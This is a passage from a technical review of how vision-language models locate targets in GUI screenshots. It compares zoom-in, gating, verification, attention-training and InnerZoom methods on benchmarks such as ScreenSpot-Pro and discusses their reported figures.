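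Other models mostly get better on these cases as they zoom in. Qwen3-VL-32B rises from 23.8% to 47.6% on the easy mislead group and from 21.6% to 54.1% on the hard one. If these screenshots became ambiguous up close, other models should have been misled too. In many of these cases, UI-Venus-72B's clicks may simply be unstable, so that any change to the image could have turned a hit into a miss. The "hardest" group also depends on the model, since Qwen3-VL-32B hits 27.2% of those targets after one zoom.

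The benchmark's biggest jumps need some caution. On the easy normal group, Qwen3-VL-32B goes from 56.1% to 92.0% with the first zoom. But its first-step scores across all five groups imply an overall accuracy of about 41%, far below the 54.0% the same paper reports for its single-pass accuracy. For UI-Venus-7B, the two figures agree.

### Deciding when to zoom

Since zooming can help some cases and spoil others, a method could try to zoom in only where it helps. Pei and colleagues base this decision on the size of the target. Their model predicts a box along with its click, and the software zooms in only if one side of the box is below a small threshold and the other is below a larger one. With this rule, the model scores 94.5% on ScreenSpot-v2. The rule avoids the harm of always zooming in, but gains only two or three correct clicks out of 1,272 over never zooming. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it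 raises accuracy from 61.6% to 70.6%.

*AdaGround* measures the target in visual tokens instead, because a 24-pixel icon may be legible in one view and illegible in another. If the shorter side of the target is $s$ pixels on the original screen, the software scales the image by $k$, and each token covers $\pi$ pixels, the target spans

$$\sigma = \frac{s\,k}{\pi}$$

tokens. For Qwen3-VL, $\pi$ is 32 (a length here, not the usual constant). On a 4K screenshot at half size, the icon spans 24 × 0.5 / 32, or about 0.4 tokens. According to *AdaGround*, accuracy climbs steeply up to about three tokens and much more slowly after that. The method therefore asks the model for the target's box and enlarges the crop until the target should span three tokens. The 24-pixel icon needs fourfold enlargement for this, while a target that already spans well over three tokens gets no zoom. The estimate comes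 from the model's own box, so if the model has boxed the wrong element, the size will be wrong too.

UI-Zoomer's gate ignores size and looks at how certain the model is. The model predicts eight boxes $b_i$ with random sampling. For each pair, the software computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. Each box also has a confidence $c_i$, the geometric mean of the probabilities of its output tokens. The gate adds the two averages:

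$$S = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} \text{IoU}(b_i,b_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_i$$

If $S$ is above a threshold, UI-Zoomer returns the box that overlaps most with the others. Otherwise it zooms in. Tang and colleagues tested both parts of the score with UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model scores 50.0% in a single pass.

| Gate uses | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between boxes | 53.9% | 60.8% |
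| Confidence | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Both | 57.6% | 61.8% |

They conclude that the two signals complement each other. But each signal has a maximum of 1, so by the rule as they state it, neither can exceed a threshold of 1.0 by itself. The first two entries in the last column would then both come from zooming in on every case and differ only by chance. The gate's benefit would be 0.7 to 1.0 points, or 11 to 16 cases. The other column fits this reading. The model's confidence is probably above 0.6 in nearly every case, so a gate that uses only confidence almost never zooms in and scores about the same as a single pass.

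On ScreenSpot-Pro, zooming in every time works nearly as well as choosing carefully when to zoom. The gate matters more on ScreenSpot-v2, where zooming in on almost every case takes nearly twice as long as a single pass and lowers accuracy. With the gate, UI-Venus-7B's accuracy rises from 94.0% to 94.9%. Some of this gain may come from the vote among eight boxes, which applies whenever the gate doesn't trigger a zoom. Tang and colleagues also tuned the threshold separately for each model and benchmark, which could account for a few of the roughly 11 extra correct clicks.

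Like voting, a gate of this kind can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, because $S$ is then high and UI-Zoomer doesn't zoom in. Jiang and colleagues studied a related signal, the distance between two successive clicks, but left out pairs in which both clicks were wrong. Among the remaining pairs, a limit of about 51 pixels separated those with two correct clicks from those with one, with 91.8% accuracy. That figure therefore doesn't cover cases where a model returns to the same wrong icon.

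### Asking the model to check its click

A model could also judge the crop or the click directly, as GUI-Cursor does, but most of its reports of a missing target are false alarms. A system that restarted after each one would mostly abandon good crops.

Asking a model to choose between several clicks can also fail. To pick ZoomClick's starting point, Jiang and colleagues marked five possible clicks on the full screenshot with numbered red dots and had Qwen3-VL-32B choose one. When Qwen3-VL-32B also did the clicking, the score after the first crop was 61.9%, compared with 67.2% when it started from its first click. Both UI-Venus models also did worse with this method. Qwen3-VL-32B had to compare the candidates at the same size that had given the clicking model trouble, and a filled dot can completely hide a small icon.

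*AdaGround* gives the model a better view and an easier question. It cuts out a window around the click, about 1,000 pixels wide on a 4K screen, enlarges it twofold and draws a red circle at the click. It then asks whether the circle is on the element that the instruction refers to. The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$v(p) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

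A click $p'$ from a closer view replaces the earlier click $p$ only if $v(p') \ge v(p)$, so the model can keep a correct first click when zooming in produces a wrong one.

The verifier also chooses between two ways of zooming. One always crops to 1288×728 pixels, doubles the crop's width and height, and accepts the new click without checking it. The other adapts the crop to the target's size in tokens and checks each step. With Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the fixed crop scores 63.5% and the adaptive one 59.6%, so checking each step does not guarantee a better result. The two methods don't always miss the same targets, and at least one of them is right in 68.9% of cases.

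These figures imply that both crops are right in 54.2% of cases and exactly one is right in 14.7%. Picking at random when they disagree would score about 61.6%, worse than always using the fixed crop. Always picking the right crop when there is one would score 68.9%. The complete system scores about 66.2%, or 14.9 points more than a single pass, which closes half the gap between the fixed crop and perfect selection. Some of this gain comes from retries. If the verifier still rejects the answer, the software crosses out that spot on the screenshot and the model tries again, which can find targets that both crops missed.

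*AdaGround* requires more evidence before concluding that a target is absent. It scores whether any element on the full screenshot could carry out the instruction, averages this score with the verifier's, and gives no answer only if the average is low. According to *AdaGround*, neither score is reliable enough alone, because the model tends to judge tiny targets to be absent. In a single pass, Qwen3-VL-8B clicked on something for all 54 OSWorld-G instructions whose target is absent. With the two checks combined, it declined to click for 15 of them, while the larger Qwen3-VL-32B declined for only eight.

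## Can training remove the need for a second look?

The methods so far work around the model's mistakes without changing the model. Training does change it, so it can also test explanations of those mistakes. If models miss because they attend to the wrong region, rewarding attention on the target should correct many misses. If they find the right region but fail to convert it into an accurate click position, improving that step should help, even with no extra image detail. In either case, a second pass on an enlarged crop should have less left to correct.

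Rewarding attention still doesn't fully separate the two causes, because models trained this way also use their attention to choose where to click. The training can therefore improve both the search and the answer.

### Rewarding attention on the target

GUI-Actor produces a special token instead of writing coordinates as digits. It scored 40.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 15.6% for a version that writes coordinates. The model's internal state at this token combines the instruction with the screenshot. A small added network, the action head, turns that state into a vector $z$ and each visual token from the vision encoder into a vector $z_i$. It then computes a weight $a_i$ for each visual token from $z$ and $z_i$, using the same formula as ordinary attention.

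During training, every visual token that touches the target's box counts as correct. If there are $n$ of them, each has a desired weight $p_i$ of $1/n$, and all other tokens have a desired weight of 0. The loss measures how far the actual weights are from the desired ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{a_i}$$

*GUI-Actor* nearly isolates the effect of the readout in one experiment, which froze Qwen2-VL-7B and trained only the special tokens and the action head, about 103 million parameters. This version scored 22.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 7.3 points more than the version trained in full to write coordinates. So the frozen model's internal states already held information about position that the fully trained model failed to write as coordinates.

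The action head may do some of the searching, since it has its own attention layer and was trained on many examples. Training the whole model with the head added another 17.8 points, so the improvement did not come from a better readout alone. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, the frozen version scored 74.9% and the model that writes coordinates scored 87.0%, which suggests that writing digits seriously hurts accuracy mainly on professional screens.

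The results during training are consistent with this. On ordinary screens, the models that write coordinates kept improving until they had trained on 80% to 90% of the data. On ScreenSpot-Pro, they peaked early and then steadily got worse, while GUI-Actor's accuracy recovered from some early dips and levelled off. The models that write coordinates may have learned a link between screen positions and numbers that didn't carry over to larger screens.

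GUI-Actor can also use a kind of second look. A separate two-billion-parameter model reviews up to 20 candidate points. Each is marked with a red circle in a 1,000×1,000-pixel crop, and the model checks whether the circle is on the right element. This raises GUI-Actor from 40.7% to 44.2% and the frozen version from 22.9% to 35.8%. So in at least 12.9% of cases, the frozen version had the target among its candidates but ranked another point higher.

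### Using the attention the model already has

*GUI-AIMA* trains the model's own attention instead of adding a head. It places a special anchor token after the screenshot and the instruction, and reads how much attention this token pays to each visual token in every layer $l$ and head $h$. The click comes from a weighted sum of these maps:

$$\hat{a}_i = \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\, a_i^{(l,h)}$$

GUI-AIMA sets the weights $w_{l,h}$ by first finding the instruction token whose internal state is most similar to those of the visual tokens overall. A head gets more weight the more attention it directs from this token to the image. This is meant to concentrate training on heads that already connect words with the image and to disturb the others as little as possible.

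The team compared several designs by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same 45,000 examples.

| Source of the click | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| GUI-Actor's added head | 36.0% |
| Attention from all instruction tokens | 37.5% |
| Anchor token, all heads weighted equally | 40.2% |
| Anchor token, heads weighted by all instruction tokens | 37.6% |
| Anchor token, heads weighted by one chosen token | 42.1% |
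| The same, with labels that favour the target's centre | 43.4% |

Weighting heads by the attention from all instruction tokens to the image, much as TAG does, worked worse than weighting them equally. Weighting them by the attention from one well-chosen token worked better than either.

After full training, many attention heads carry information about the target's position. The model scores 53.8% with all its heads, 53.5% with only the 30% that have the highest weights, and still 38.1% with only the 30% that have the lowest.

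The method helps some models much more than others. Training on 45,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 16.1% to 43.4%. The same examples raised the score of InternVL3.5-4B, a model from another family, only from 18.1% to 19.9%. InternVL3.5 divides large images into tiles, so its visual tokens are organised differently, but the paper doesn't test whether this explains the gap.

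### Removing stray attention and sharpening the peak

In *V2P*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept GUI-Actor's design and training data but changed what the training rewards. They had found two faults in earlier models' attention maps. Some attention fell on the background or on elements similar to the target, and attention on the target itself was often spread evenly or drifted to the edges.

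For the first fault, they add a penalty for attention outside the target's box:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = \sum_{i\ \text{outside}} w_i\,a_i, \qquad w_i = A_k\,a_i$$

where $A_k$ is the weight on a target token. The penalty therefore grows with the square of a stray weight. In the earlier example with a grid of weights, the stray token at 18% would cost 324 times as much as a background token at 1%.

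Attention weights add up to one, so GUI-Actor's loss already penalises attention on the background indirectly when it rewards attention on the target. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier losses don't penalise background attention, but their new term mainly adds a larger penalty for a single stray peak than for the same amount of attention spread thinly. When a look-alike has taken nearly all the attention, $A_k$ is close to zero and so is the penalty, so the correction is left mostly to the original loss.

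To address the second fault, they replace GUI-Actor's equal labels with a bell-shaped peak centred on the target. The peak's width depends on the target's size, and each visual token's desired weight is the part of the peak that falls inside that token.

Equal labels are a particular problem for small icons. Suppose a 24-pixel icon extends 20 pixels into one 28-pixel token and 4 pixels into the next, both across and down. It touches four tokens, and GUI-Actor's labels give each of them 25%. But only one has its centre on the icon. If the software clicks the centre of the token with the most attention, it will miss the icon for three of the four tokens that the labels treat as equally good. GUI-AIMA's final labels, which combine overlap with distance from the centre, would give the four tokens about 85%, 7%, 7% and 1%.

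V2P-7B scores 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 44.6% for GUI-Actor on the same backbone. Removing the central peak lowers the score by 5.0 points, and removing the suppression as well lowers it by another 3.2, to about GUI-Actor's level. More of the gain therefore seems to come from aiming better at the target than from avoiding the wrong region, although removing the two parts in the opposite order could give a different split.

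*GUI-AIMA* provides independent evidence that the labels help. Training GUI-Actor-3B with labels that favour the centre raised its score from 37.6% to 42.8%. The GUI-AIMA model reached 49.8% with the same data and labels, so using the model's own attention helped too.

### What a zoom still adds

Training on more examples doesn't make zooming less useful for GUI-AIMA. Its second pass crops a 616×616-pixel area around the first click and enlarges it twofold. The table shows ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy for models trained on different amounts of data.

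| Training examples | Text | Icons | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 61.0% | 14.9% | 43.4% |
| 259,000 | 62.0% | 30.0% | 49.8% |
| 259,000, with zoom | 69.5% | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| 509,000 | 62.1% | 40.2% | 53.8% |
| 509,000, with zoom | 70.0% | 47.9% | 61.5% |

(The earlier counts of corrected and lost clicks come from a run that started at 47.1%.)

The zoom raises accuracy by 7.2 points for the model trained on 259,000 examples and by 7.7 points for the one trained on 509,000. The second model makes fewer mistakes without the zoom, so the net gain as a share of misses rises from 14% to 17%. Because the crop is centred on the first click, the clicks that the zoom corrects must already have been in the right part of the screen.

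Accuracy on text barely changes as the training set grows elevenfold, while accuracy on icons nearly triples. The last 250,000 examples, all from desktop software, add 10.2 points on icons but only 0.1 on text. This suggests that the model needed to learn what specialised icons mean, and that the remaining errors on text have a different cause. Zooming raises text accuracy by almost eight points with no further training, so that cause may be a lack of visible detail.

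That can't fully explain the difference between text and icons, since zooming helps icons about as much. The mix of training data also changed along with its size. Still, the results suggest that training and zooming correct partly different misses. If extra training had made the closer view unnecessary, the gain from zooming should have shrunk.

On OSWorld-G-Refine, a version of OSWorld-G with reworded instructions, the gain from zooming also hardly changes, from 5.5 points with the smaller training run to 5.3 with the larger one.

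A second pass is also fairly quick for a model that doesn't write coordinates. On OSWorld-G, GUI-AIMA takes 779 milliseconds for one pass and 1,017 for two. A version that writes coordinates takes 1,135 milliseconds for a single pass because it generates a longer answer. However, GUI-AIMA needs 10.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8.4 for the version that writes coordinates.

### How InnerZoom carries detail to the answer

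InnerZoom, the method in *One Forward Beats Two*, tests the readout explanation more directly. The model still writes coordinates, but its later layers get extra information about the region that earlier layers attended to. The team found that attention often covers the target in the middle layers, and took this as a sign that information about the target's location fades before the model answers.

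InnerZoom adds this information during a single pass:

1. **Find the region.** At layer 19, the software selects the three highest-scoring regions, by the same procedure that the team used to measure where the model attends.
2. **Retrieve finer detail.** Before the language model receives the image, Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of 16-pixel patches into one visual token. InnerZoom goes back to the vision encoder's output from before this merging and takes the separate patch vectors for the selected regions.
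3. **Summarise it in two slots.** A slot is a vector that stores information as it passes from layer to layer. One is meant for the target and the other for its surroundings.
4. **Update the slots.** At layers 20, 23, 26 and 29, each slot reads the patch vectors again, guided by what the model has worked out so far.
5. **Return the detail to the image tokens.** The software mixes the contents of the slots into the visual tokens of the selected regions, so that the model can use them while it writes the coordinates.

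In step 4, each slot $j$ has a query vector $q_j$ that combines its current contents with the instruction and the state of the model. The patch vectors supply the keys $K$ and values $V$. (A key determines how much attention something receives, and a value is the information it passes on.) The slot computes a candidate update

$$\tilde{z}_j = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_j K^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \beta_j \log \pi\right)V$$

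where $\pi$ favours patches near the estimated target and $\beta_j$ is a learned number that sets how strongly. A gate $g_j$ between 0 and 1 then decides how much of the update to accept:

$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + g_j\,(\tilde{z}_j - z_j)$$

A gate of 0 keeps the slot's old contents, a gate of 1 replaces them, and a gate of 0.25 moves them a quarter of the way toward the new ones. The gate has a separate value for each component of the vector, so a slot can keep some information while updating the rest.

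Step 5 changes only the keys and values of the selected visual tokens. If $h_r$ is the state of a selected token and $u_r$ is what it reads from the slots, InnerZoom computes

$$\hat{h}_r = h_r + \eta_r\,W u_r, \qquad k_r = W_K \hat{h}_r, \qquad v_r = W_V \hat{h}_r$$

where $\eta_r$ is another learned gate and the $W$ matrices convert one kind of vector into another. The rest of the screenshot stays available unchanged, so a wrong region doesn't prevent the model from clicking elsewhere. In this respect InnerZoom is safer than a crop, which removes everything outside it.

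The earlier experiment boosted attention on a region, which could only make the model draw more on visual tokens it already had. InnerZoom adds finer information to those tokens, and the model learns to use it during training.

Using fewer layers or a different number of slots lowers the average score over six benchmarks, measured before the final stage of training. It falls from 64.2% to 61.0% with only two layers, to 62.5% with one slot and to 62.8% with three. Updating at every layer from 20 onwards gives 64.3%, although the number of added parameters rises from 180 million to 722 million. Extra capacity by itself is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit, though a baseline with 180 million ordinary parameters would be a better check. (The paper describes the updating network as shared between layers, but its parameter count grows by 45 million with each layer, so at least some of it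 isn't shared.)

### InnerZoom against a second pass

To measure what InnerZoom's design adds, the team trained a baseline without it on the same data. They trained both models first on 283,000 examples, then on another 100,000 with a reward for each click inside the target's box. The table gives accuracy for the four-billion-parameter versions.

| | UI-Vision | OSWorld-G-Refine | OSWorld-G | ScreenSpot-Pro |
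|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.8% | 65.7% | 57.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with zoom | 26.8% | 71.5% | 61.0% | 63.1% |
| Trained baseline | 34.0% | 67.2% | 58.3% | 62.6% |
| Trained baseline with zoom | 36.4% | 72.5% | 62.8% | 67.3% |
| InnerZoom, one pass | 40.2% | 73.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |

*One Forward Beats Two* reports in its abstract that InnerZoom gains an average of 5.3 points over the trained baseline, but these figures average to 5.5. InnerZoom beats the baseline with zoom by 1.3 points on average, though it trails by 1.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. Most of the lead comes from UI-Vision, and without that benchmark the average lead would be about half a point.

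The loss on ScreenSpot-Pro is about 17 cases, few enough to be chance. But the loss is larger for the versions with two billion parameters, where the baseline scores 51.3%, zooming raises it to 56.2%, and InnerZoom reaches 53.5%. So InnerZoom's gain is about three quarters of the gain from zooming with the larger model, and less than half with the smaller one.

Ordinary training also provides some of the benefit of zooming on this benchmark. Zooming adds 10.0 points to the original 4-billion-parameter model's score but only 4.7 to the trained baseline's. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the gain falls from 12.6 points to 4.9. In GUI-AIMA, by contrast, more training left the gain unchanged, but that comparison was between two models already trained for grounding.

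On UI-Vision, training adds 9.2 points and zooming with the original model adds only 2.0, which suggests that resolution was not the main problem there. InnerZoom's 3.8-point lead over zooming may come partly from keeping the whole screen in view, including any landmark the instruction mentions. InnerZoom scores 25.4% on the benchmark's spatial instructions, compared with 18.4% for MAI-UI-4B, a model of the same size, although different training could also explain the difference.

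The mistakes that remain often concern meaning. The paper's examples include specialised commands, instructions that fit several elements, and cases where the model treats text on the screen as part of the instruction. A second look or finer detail would not obviously correct these.

InnerZoom takes 18% to 27% longer than the trained baseline, while zooming takes 56% to 94% longer. According to the abstract, InnerZoom takes up to 31.8% less time than zooming, but a later section gives a range of 23.8% to 35.7%. Estimated computation falls by about 29%. The zoom baseline runs its second pass only in some cases, so the saving would be larger if it always zoomed. The saving would probably be smaller for a model like GUI-AIMA, whose second pass takes less than a third as long as its first.

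### Detail lost before and after the vision encoder

ScreenSpot-Pro is the most important benchmark for this comparison because its screenshots are large enough to lose detail before the model receives them. Suppose one icon has alternating black and white lines, each one pixel wide, and another is a flat grey square. If the software halves the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, both icons become the same grey. The vision encoder then receives identical pixels for both, so the rest of the model can't distinguish them by appearance. The model might still guess from the icon's place in the toolbar, and training could improve that guess, but only a new crop from the original screenshot can recover the lines.

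Merging patches into visual tokens loses detail differently, because the separate patch vectors still exist when the language model runs and InnerZoom can retrieve them without another look at the screen. At full resolution, a 24-pixel icon touches one to four of Qwen3-VL's 32-pixel visual tokens but four to nine of the 16-pixel patches, so the patches can record more of its shape and position.

If the software shrinks the screenshot to half size, the icon is only 12 pixels wide and touches between one and four patches. Retrieving the unmerged vectors then gives a grid about as fine as the merged tokens would at full size. This makes up for the coarser grid but doesn't restore the lines lost when the image shrank.

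This could explain why InnerZoom does well on most benchmarks but falls behind zooming on ScreenSpot-Pro. The paper makes a similar point when discussing its limitations: a second pass can show more detail on very wide or dual-screen images. Elsewhere, it attributes the gap to the shape of those images, because a crop looks more like the screenshots the model trained on. It doesn't test either explanation.

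Zooming can also help when the software hasn't shrunk the screenshot, as it did with Indeed-UI. An enlarged crop spreads an icon over more patches, but InnerZoom can't do this because its patches have a fixed size. It also reduces distraction only partly, because the rest of the screen stays in view.

Testing both methods on the same screenshots at several resolutions would help separate these explanations. If shrinking is responsible, zooming's lead should grow as the input gets smaller and disappear at full resolution. If the shape of the image matters, the lead should be concentrated in dual-screen cases, even at full resolution. A lead that remained on single screens at full resolution would suggest that the model benefits from seeing the icon across more patches or with fewer distractions.
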